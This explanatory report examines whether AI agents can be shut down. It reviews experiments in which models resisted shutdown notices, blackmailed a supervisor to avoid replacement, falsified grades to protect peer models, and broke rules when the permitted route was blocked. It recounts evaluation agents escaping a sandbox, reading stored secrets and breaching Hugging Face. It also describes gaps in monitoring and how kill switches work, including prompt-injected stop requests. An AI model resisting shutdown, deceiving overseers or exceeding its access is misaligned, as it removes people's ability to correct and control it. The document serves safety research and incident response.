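| A request is evidence of danger | The agent may not value learning people's preferences, or may not be certain to learn them | Published: Neth, also about the off-switch game |
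| Agents will have some regard for human wishes | A trained aversion to interference may be too narrow or too weak | Published: Thornley |
| Agents will have enough regard to avoid catastrophe | Realistic training could produce agents that are indifferent to human wishes or badly mistaken about them | Open: Thorstad names this reply and leaves defenders to support it |
| Values that fit the training are not equally likely | Shutdown requests and catastrophic risks may be so rare in training that behaviour there is still poorly controlled | Open: Thorstad grants the concern but says the theorem doesn't show it |
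| The equal-length design costs performance | Neutral agents can still be useful where they can't choose their own lifespan | Published: Thornley, in 2025; not yet tested |
| The equal-length design costs performance | People can decide how long the agent runs, so it rarely needs to seek more time itself | Open |

The published replies about requests show that Thorstad's argument depends on partly aligning agents with human wishes. Thorstad accepts this but thinks only modest success is needed, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always obey him but won't eat him. Thornley argues that full alignment is hard, but that doesn't show that the partial alignment Thorstad needs is hard too. Defenders would need evidence of how strongly trained agents weigh human wishes when the stakes are high, which the theorems don't provide.

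How much performance is lost depends on who controls the agent's running time. A company that runs an agent in sessions of fixed length loses little if the agent makes no effort to extend them. It loses more if a session ends ten minutes before the agent would have finished a backup, and a person has to notice that the backup is incomplete. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that its measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word, and Cullen and colleagues plan to test how well neutral agents perform when the score covers everything they achieve, regardless of how long they run.

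## What models have done when told to shut down

Theory predicts that many kinds of goals will lead an agent to show shutdown resistance, which means preventing or delaying its own shutdown. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models do this. Most experiments come from outside the companies that develop the models. The main exceptions are a study by Anthropic and a reply by two Google DeepMind researchers to earlier work.

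### Simple problems and a shutdown notice

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked on an isolated computer and requested simple mathematics problems one at a time. Partway through, it received a notice that its next request would shut the machine down. A model that complied made the request and left the remaining problems unsolved. Schlatter and colleagues counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown and went on working.

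Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials when the prompt gave no instruction about it. He doesn't find this surprising, because the prompt set a task and gave the models no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

An instruction to allow shutdown greatly reduced some models' resistance to it. When placed in the user's message, the instruction cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the message added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

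The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message, and nobody has explained why the instruction was less effective there. This is a problem for operators, because the system prompt is the obvious place for a rule about shutdown. Perez takes the result as a sign that an instruction, however firmly worded, is only one influence on what a model does. Across all the wordings and positions, the highest rate of resistance despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97 per cent.

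A small outside replication is consistent with this finding. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research project ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times with the instruction in the system prompt. The model resisted in about 15 per cent of runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in the original study. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance.

The first results, from May 2025, are now mainly of historical interest. In those tests, o3 interfered with shutdown in 79 of the 100 runs that included no instruction to allow it.

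### Three explanations

Training may have given the models a drive to finish tasks. Developers reward models for solving problems, so a model that gets around obstacles gets more reward than one that gives up, and may learn to treat a shutdown as another obstacle. Ambiguous instructions are another possible explanation, since the prompt asked for a complete set of answers and also for compliance with a shutdown that made this impossible. The models may also have been protecting their own continued operation, either because it is useful for many goals or because they were imitating stories about AI from their training data.

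*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) tested the second explanation with its own version of the experiment. The two Google DeepMind researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, their company's model, 1,000 times under each of five conditions.

| Condition | Runs in which the model allowed shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told to allow shutdown | 84% |
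| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

They also ran o3 and o4-mini 500 times each under the last three conditions, and both always complied. Even with no resistance in 500 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The BlueDot replication tested o4-mini with the clarified wording and found no resistance in 100 runs.

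The 7 per cent figure covers only runs in which Gemini complied immediately. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything else as a failure, including an attempt to save work first, so the other 93 per cent of runs were not all sabotage. Some failed because the model stopped issuing commands, apparently in order to comply. The clarified wording therefore also told the model how to let the shutdown happen.

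Gemini's written reasoning suggests another source of confusion. In a third of the failed runs without advance instructions, the reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. Gemini failed less often after being told to allow shutdown, but the same possibility came up in 89 per cent of those failures. In the discussion under the post, one of the two researchers compares this to an escape room, where a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume the announcement is part of the challenge.

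Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the experiment shows a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions and is poor evidence of a survival drive. They don't rule out a weak preference for staying on, or claim that their wording would work elsewhere. The title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper also connects resistance to shutdown with the unfinished task, so the two groups disagree more about how much clear wording can achieve than about a survival drive.

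Grok 4, which Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test, resisted shutdown in 67 per cent of trials even though the message said that shutdown should go ahead at the expense of the task. Ambiguity doesn't easily explain that result. A clear instruction can also stop a behaviour without revealing what caused it. One commenter argues that the models probably work out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but give that less weight than an explicit order.

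In reply, one of the researchers distinguishes a model that avoids shutdown to finish an assigned task from one that has a lasting goal of its own. An operator can tell the first model that shutdown comes first, and it will probably comply. The commenter thinks the distinction matters less, because a model that decides afresh in every task to avoid shutdown would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal. They disagree mainly about whether people can write rules in ordinary language that cover unforeseen situations.

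### Threats of replacement

Self-preservation is harder to dismiss as an explanation in Anthropic's experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a fictional company's emails. In the version Thorstad describes, the emails revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

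Other models behaved similarly. In one variation, Lynch and colleagues gave the models no explicit goal and told them that the replacement had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be harmful. Others expressed doubt about the assurance or wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues think the blackmail probably resulted from a mixture of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the setup.

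The scene is highly artificial. A few emails supply a threat, a deadline and a secret that could be used to remove the threat, as in a thriller. A model might simply be continuing a familiar kind of story, but Anthropic found more of this behaviour when a model's reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test, which counts against that explanation.

The forum post *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* extends the ambiguity explanation to these experiments. That explanation has to account for Anthropic's finding that blackmail continued despite explicit warnings in the prompt, whereas clear wording ended three models' resistance in the mathematics test. It also has to account for the variation without an assigned goal, which gave the models no unfinished task.

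In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models for self-preservation without asking them about it. They gave each model 1,000 comparisons between an installed system and a slightly better successor. The model judged every comparison twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the successor. They counted a pair of judgements as self-preservation if the model recommended keeping the installed system when in that role but replacing it when in the role of the successor. The rate exceeded 40 per cent for 13 of the models and ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast.

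This shows that the assigned role changed the advice. It's weaker evidence of self-preservation, because a model that argued for whichever side it was given would score 100 per cent. Longer reasoning reduced the effect, with gpt-oss-20b scoring 69.8 per cent on its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9 per cent on its highest. The models also only gave recommendations, and none was facing shutdown itself.

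### When the permitted route is blocked

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven workplace tasks, two of which involve shutdown. In one, the agent must save the results of a machine-learning run before a cost control ends the run. In the other, it must submit its analyses before the company retires the computer it is using. Every task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbid. In these two tasks, the shortcut is to interfere with the shutdown controls.

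Models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent, across all seven tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues then changed one feature of the tasks at a time.

| Change | Effect on the rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The official procedure cannot finish the task | +15.7 |
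| The rules permit the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The rules are vague | +4.8 |
| The prompt describes success as critical | 0.0 |
| The prompt also describes the stakes as existential | −0.5 |

Models took a shortcut that the rules forbade in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure was available, and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Ambiguity in the rules can't explain much of that increase. In 69 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed, the model had opened the relevant rules before breaking them, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 to 4 in 18 runs, and so did an approved way to report that the task was blocked.

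These results allow a rough comparison of the three explanations.

| Test | Drive to finish the task predicts | Ambiguous instructions predict | Self-preservation predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task | Compliance | Compliance | Resistance | Three models always complied |
| The prompt puts shutdown first | Some resistance | Compliance | Some resistance | Three models always complied; Grok 4 resisted in 2% of trials |
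| The prompt says the shutdown is permanent | No change | No change | More resistance | No change in the DeepMind test |
| The model has no assigned goal but faces replacement | Compliance | Compliance | Resistance | Most models used blackmail |
| The official route is blocked but the rules are clear | More rule-breaking | No change | No change | The rate rose by 15.7 points |

The evidence on permanent shutdown is mixed. In early versions of the mathematics test, models resisted more when told they would never run again. That warning may have made the situation seem fictional, and the prompt had no instruction as clear as the one in the DeepMind test. A drive to finish the task, made worse by unclear instructions, explains most of the results from ordinary tasks. The main exception is the blackmail experiment.

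### Thorstad's four reasons for caution

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown, but he argues, for four reasons, that we can learn little from the study by Schlatter and colleagues about the catastrophic cases that concern him.

1. **Nothing harmful was at stake.** A model that goes on solving mathematics problems endangers nobody, and it might behave differently if continuing would do serious damage. This limits what the study shows about catastrophes. It matters less to a company that wants to stop an agent from deleting the wrong files, because the agent may see nothing harmful in its work.

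2. **It is one study of one task.** Thorstad draws on a general warning from philosophers of science against broad inferences from single studies. Later experiments have added other tasks, and they found resistance in several of them, often at much lower rates.

3. **The problem lies largely with Grok 4.** Thorstad notes that people already regard this model as unusually risky, and suggests that most results for the other twelve count against widespread resistance. That is a fair reading of the tests with an instruction in the user's message. But with the instruction in the system prompt, o4-mini still resisted in nearly a quarter of trials.

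4. **Clearer instructions can remove the behaviour.** Thorstad relies on Rajamanoharan and Nanda here, and concludes that people should state a shutdown request and the reasons for it clearly. This is good advice, but an operator often has to write the instructions before knowing how an emergency will unfold.

In February 2026, Palisade Research, the group behind the mathematics study, published *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, which describes a language model controlling a robot dog as it patrolled a room. When the model saw a person press a red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Ten trials are too few for a useful estimate, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but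 didn't eliminate it.

Perez also thinks the experiments show that resistance is possible, but not that it is common. He adds that resistance takes effect only through the program around the model. In the robot test, for example, that program let the model act on the controls the button depended on, which an ordinary emergency stop would not have allowed.

### Requests that the model can verify

In real use, an agent may not know who sent a shutdown request. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore let agents check a digital signature that only the operator could produce. They inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents at work, then observed what seven recent models did next. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse or check the signature first. The researchers, who include Thornley, work outside the companies whose models they tested.

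The recordings came from two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. None of the seven models complied in every setting.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the benchmark tests without signatures. They had also hidden unauthorised stop requests in files and query results that the agents read. The correct response to these requests was to keep working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

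| Model | Failed to stop for a genuine request, with signatures | Failed to stop for a genuine request, without signatures | Stopped for a hidden request, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
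| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, most models that missed fewer genuine shutdown requests also obeyed more of the hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for nearly every genuine request, but also for most of the hidden ones. Fable 5 ignored all but one of the hidden requests, but missed almost a quarter of the genuine ones. Some of what looks like shutdown resistance may therefore be a defence against prompt injection. With signatures, six of the seven models on this benchmark missed fewer genuine requests, including Fable 5, which missed none.

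They did not remove the problem entirely. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the failures, or less than 1 per cent of all tests, came after the agent checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. Some of the failures may have been accidental, because in nearly a fifth of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

The reasons the agents gave varied. In 39 per cent of the failures on Terminal-Bench, the agent commented that the request looked suspicious. Most of these comments came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common reason was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, the agent gave no reason in about half the failures and cited being nearly finished in 14 per cent. SWE-bench failures also became more frequent later in the recordings, rising from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent. This fits a drive to finish the task, although a model's stated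 reason isn't always what caused its behaviour.

The wording of the request had a large effect when there were no signatures. On Terminal-Bench, agents failed to stop 31.1 per cent of the time when the request said their token budget was nearly used up, but only 3.1 per cent of the time when it came from a human overseer. Kimi K3 responded to one budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator who wants an agent to stop should probably not mention that time or money is running out.

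When agents failed to stop in the tests without signatures, 77 per cent of the time they kept working without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who looked only for open refusals would therefore miss most of the agents that hadn't stopped.

Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues had two other models rate how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The SWE-chat transcripts, with the shutdown request included, averaged 0.79, no higher than the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use. The benchmark transcripts were easier to recognise as tests, scoring about 0.95 or higher. These ratings are only indirect evidence of whether the tested models recognised the tests.

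The low failure rates measure only how agents responded to a shutdown request after it arrived. Unlike the mathematics test, this one gave agents no chance to prevent a request, and the test program blocked any further commands they issued. An agent that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would have received a perfect score. The results are also limited to software engineering tasks.

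### Protecting another model

When developers use one model to supervise another, a shutdown may also fail because the supervisor protects the model it is supposed to assess. Potter and colleagues at Berkeley tested this in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) by asking a model to grade another model's work or look after the server that held the other model's weights. Grading honestly or following instructions would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion.

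To protect another AI model, some models inflated its grade, interfered with its shutdown or moved its weights to another server. In Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the research, says, "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all". The models had read about their relationship with the other model in documents they came across during the task. In some cases, a model falsified the grade only when it believed people weren't watching.

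*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication with five of the models, confirms that peer preservation occurs and is generally more common when the two models have a record of working well together. The samples were too small to confirm the size of the effect. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they repeated their own tests on Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the model in the meantime.

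The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low grade. The four models tested protected the employee about as often as they had protected the other AI. This suggests a general reluctance to harm a colleague and makes loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation, though a model that falsifies a grade to spare a colleague is still a poor supervisor.

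More capable models did not consistently show the behaviour more often. Among five Qwen3.5 models, the smaller ones tended to show it more. Longer reasoning increased it in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. In almost all the Kimi K2.5 transcripts that showed the behaviour, the model acknowledged in its reasoning that there was a conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. Claude models sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal still delays the shutdown, but the people in charge at least learn that they need another supervisor.

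## Stopping systems that are already deployed

A company that controls the computers an agent runs on, and can end the process from outside, can halt the agent even if it would resist a request to stop. In a working service, somebody first has to notice the problem, alert the right people and decide to act. After the halt, staff have to remove the agent's access, deal with the instructions it has already sent, and work out when it is safe to restart.

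### A payment agent, from alert to restart

Suppose a company has an agent that reads suppliers' invoices and sends payment orders to the company's bank. At 10:00 it starts sending orders to pay forged invoices, one $2,000 order a minute. At 10:10 a monitor detects that several new suppliers share a bank account and alerts an employee. She checks the invoices, decides at 10:29 that they are forged, and ends the agent's process at 10:30. By then the agent has sent 30 orders. The bank has paid 10 of them immediately and is holding the other 20 for a batch at noon.

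| Step | Effect | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | This process sends no 31st order | 30 orders, worth $60,000 |
| Revoke its credentials and network access | Restarted or related processes can't send orders either | The same 30 orders |
| Cancel the orders the bank is holding | Saves $40,000 if the request arrives before noon | 10 completed payments |
| Ask the receiving bank to return the money | May recover some of the remaining $20,000 | Whatever the forger has already moved |
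| Restart the agent | It resumes paying legitimate invoices | A risk of paying some of them twice |

If an agent has already sent a payment order, the bank will still carry it out after the agent is halted. Revoking the agent's credentials is a separate step, because other processes may hold them too. The agent may also have started helper agents that are still running, or a supervising program may restart it automatically because the halt looks like a crash.

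An invoice may be paid twice if the employee ends the process after it has sent a legitimate order but before it has recorded doing so. When the agent restarts, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Engineers can prevent this by giving each order a unique number and having the bank reject repeated numbers.

Most of the loss in this example comes from the half hour before the halt. Deciding ten minutes earlier would have prevented ten payments, while a faster halt would have prevented one at most. In a real case at Anthropic, most of the delay also came before the response. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, describes how contractors obtained a key in April 2026 that gave them access to some of Anthropic's models for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about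 it.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested most of these steps on real systems. The agents that broke in were part of an internal OpenAI evaluation, not a product. The evaluation measured how well OpenAI's models could attack computers, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the agents broke out to look for solutions to the exercises. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these made up 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another.

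| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags suspicious scanning in OpenAI's research network. Staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5 | After a shared server fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume, using a rebuilt server. |
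| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual account activity on its own systems. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the evaluation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face attack and blocks the evaluation from running. |
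| July 23 | Staff report that they have shut down all jobs using that family of research models. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds another version of the model still in use and shuts it down. |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agent was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came two days later and concerned their activity inside OpenAI.

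The alert of June 27 shows that detecting a problem is of little use if nobody decides to stop the system. Two weeks before the break-in, staff understood roughly what the agents were doing and let the evaluation continue. They halted it in early July but restarted it too soon. Staff had closed the route the agents had used, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know how significant it was that agents were exchanging messages through the server. Agents found another way out less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online.

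On July 19, responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, gained full control of a machine and created an administrator account, which responders deleted shortly after midnight. The agents solved one of the intended exercises three minutes before the stop began. At Hugging Face, the agents had gone from running code in one place to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so a response that takes half a day can easily come too late.

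Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since expanded its use of programs that check a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to bypass security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts page responders at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

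The new rule changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. On June 27, staff had an explanation for the alert and saw no need to stop. Under the new rule, an explanation would not have been enough, because the scanning was real. On July 19, the rule's two half-hour periods would have led to a pause by about 13:03, before the agents read the secrets. However, the rule applies to severe alerts from the new monitoring, while that day's alert came from a different tool and may have looked minor at first.

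OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this claim after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't say how many false alarms the same system would have raised.

The rule still depends on people responding when they are paged. In August, OpenAI was developing a way to terminate evaluations automatically if they don't respond within a short time. On November 9, it announced Control Room, a central system that can stop jobs across its research infrastructure. The monitoring system may stop a job itself, depending on the details and severity of an alert, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

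ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the switch works. Each job receives an identifier linked to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe to run. Before the model produces output, the software that runs it checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. Once a person or monitor marks the job as stopped, the software refuses its requests.

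The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions instead of checking every request anew. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about seven more actions in that time. The job's own code also keeps running after the model's output stops. If the payment agent worked this way and its code already had a list of orders to send, the code might keep sending them. The 35 seconds start only when someone gives the instruction to stop, so a delay like the one on July 19 would remain unless responders also decided faster.

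Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says the systems serving its customers were already centralised, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, Kontrolden Çıkan Yapay Zekâları Durduracak Bir Sistem Geliştirdi*.

### Monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic introduced an automatic stop after its own models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs and ends the task without waiting for human approval, then alerts a person to review the stop. Anthropic does not report how often the classifier misses such behaviour or stops a task wrongly.

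*Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* (noze) reports that another Anthropic monitor flagged 1 per cent of actions when it read the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when that reasoning was removed.

A monitor also misses problems in anything it doesn't read. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed evaluations after the fact and only in samples. According to ai.rud.is, its automated review of other internal traffic covered all of some kinds but only 0.2 per cent of another. If a monitor checks 0.2 per cent of calls at random, an agent that makes 100 calls has an 18 per cent chance of having any of them checked. In one case, an unmonitored agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone.

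Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors for eleven months, which went unnoticed for a similar reason. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that the setting that disabled the filters also disabled their logging. With no record of what the filters would have caught, Anthropic had to search the stored conversations afterwards.

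### Who can stop what

Feldgoise and colleagues point out in their November 2026 briefing that every level offers both narrow and broad stops. A network operator can block one address or many. The right choice depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through an ordinary account, the provider can restrict that account. If an agent has escaped without its developer noticing, stopping it may take several broader measures by different organisations. The table applies this to the payment agent, assuming that the company rents the model from a developer and runs the surrounding program on a cloud provider's machines.

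| Who | What they can stop | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | The model's output and the customer's account | The customer's program, orders already sent, and other companies' models |
| The cloud provider | The machines and network connections it rents out | Processes on other machines |
| The customer | The agent's process, its credentials and its permission to make payments | The model itself and other customers' agents |
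| The government | Anything that the others can stop, if the law lets it order them to | Systems run by people outside its jurisdiction or unknown to it |

The customer is best placed to make a narrow stop. It knows which payments are normal, can withdraw the agent's access to the bank without affecting anyone else, and is the party the bank will listen to about cancelling an order. The developer may see only text about invoices, and the cloud provider sees only a program running normally. But the customer can't tell whether the same fault is affecting a thousand other companies, and the developer might be able to.

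Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations that build or run agents to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so that they can rapidly "pull the plug" if an agent behaves unexpectedly, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. The NCSC also recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy, monitoring its activity, and making each action attributable to a particular system or user. Attribution matters in an emergency because staff can't revoke one agent's credentials if ten agents share them. Formal guidance will eventually replace this interim advice, which was published on August 20, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

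Several companies sell or have developed tools for stopping deployed AI systems. Besides MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", The Indian Express mentions kill switches from Nvidia, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. The claims that these products work come from their makers, and there appear to be no published independent tests. A buyer would need to know whether a product only ends the process or also revokes credentials and cancels queued instructions.

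Feldgoise and colleagues also ask how anyone will verify that a stop has worked. OpenAI's experience shows why verification is necessary. Six days after staff reported that the research models had been shut down, the company found another version.

### When someone else has a copy

There may be no way to stop a model once its weights have left the developer's control, although Axios reports that President Trump has suggested people "always have something to stop them". The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it. The developer can end its own processes, close accounts and even delete its original, but none of this affects a copy on someone else's machines.

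A copy of a model's weights also comes without the filters that run beside the model, whether someone stole the weights or the developer published them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 runs with broader classifiers, and only invited organisations may use Mythos 5. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, without Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic designed its current protections against theft to resist criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. It acknowledges that no leading developer, itself included, can yet protect weights against the most capable states.

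Some content-based stops are copied along with the model because they are in its weights. These include trained refusals, any disposition to accept shutdown, circuit breakers and the other built-in designs. However, anyone who holds the weights can remove or weaken most of them.

Stop messages may still work, because the copy has to read web pages to work as an agent. But in KILLBENCH they seldom halted agents whose operators had told them to ignore such messages. All these stops therefore work mainly when the operator hasn't tried to disable them, such as when a company downloads an open model for ordinary work and finds its agent misbehaving.

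The remaining options against a determined holder are outside the model. A cloud provider can shut down a copy running on its machines, if someone identifies it. A bank can freeze an account whichever model is sending the orders, and a company under attack can cut off access to its own systems, as Hugging Face did. None of these measures stops a copy running on the holder's own hardware, so that copy can look for another target.

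### What a halt costs

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. Whether to halt a service depends on how likely the alert is to be real and on what each mistake would cost. If *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *H* the harm that a halt would prevent and *C* the cost of halting, then halting is worthwhile when

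*p* × *H* > *C*.

Suppose pausing a payment service for half an hour costs its users $50,000, while a real attack would cost them $2 million over the same period. A pause is then justified if the alert has more than a 2.5 per cent chance of being real. If staff can suspend only the suspicious agent, at a cost of $500, the threshold falls to 0.025 per cent. The lower threshold applies only if suspending that agent contains the problem.

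OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits research because a mistaken pause mainly wastes time and computing power. The same rule would be harder to justify for a service that schedules ambulances, because people could die if it were down for half an hour. Staff need a safe way to take over the scheduling before they can risk stopping the system on suspicion.

A kill switch can cause outages. Control Room works like a dead man's switch, so model output stops if Control Room fails. If such a system worked 99.9 per cent of the time, its failures would halt everything that depended on it for about nine hours a year. A hospital might prefer to keep its ordinary systems running through a short failure of the switch and restrict the automatic halt to agents that can do serious damage.

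Planning for a shutdown can also make the shutdown less effective. Software that switches to another developer's model keeps a service running through an outage, but it would let the payment agent go on paying forged invoices after the first developer had stopped it. The software has to distinguish an outage from a deliberate stop, and after a deliberate stop it should pass the work to people until someone has found out what went wrong.

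## How the reliability of a kill switch can be measured

Before a company relies on a kill switch, it needs to know how often the switch will fail when needed. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants already have a measure for this.

### Failure on demand

A demand is an occasion when the switch should stop the system, such as a dangerous rise in pressure or an agent starting to copy a staff list. The probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which the switch fails to stop it. If a switch should have halted 200 harmful runs and missed 6, the estimate is 3 per cent.

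IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives these bands for functions that rarely have to act:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
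| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

For functions that are called on more than once a year, engineers count dangerous failures per hour instead. The weakest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours (about eleven years), according to the manufacturer PR electronics. To meet that limit on a service with 10 harmful sessions a day, a kill switch would have to miss fewer than about one in 42,000 of them.

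A shutdown valve can seize months before anyone needs it, and nobody notices because it normally stands open. Engineers therefore carry out proof tests, which the engineer Rausand, in *Reliability of Safety Systems*, defines as tests that reveal undetected faults so that someone can repair them. If faults arise at a rate *λ* and the tests are a time *T* apart, a fault lasts half the interval on average before a test finds it. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly

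*λT*/2.

In the 61508 Association's worked example, each valve develops 2.1 hidden dangerous faults per million hours. If it is tested once a year, it fails on about 0.9 per cent of demands. Testing twice as often would halve the failure rate from faults the test can find. A test that closes the valve without checking for internal leaks finds about 85 per cent of hidden dangerous faults. In the same example, a complete system reduces risk by a factor of 777 if the tests are perfect. With imperfect tests and a larger allowance for faults that several parts share, the factor falls to 295.

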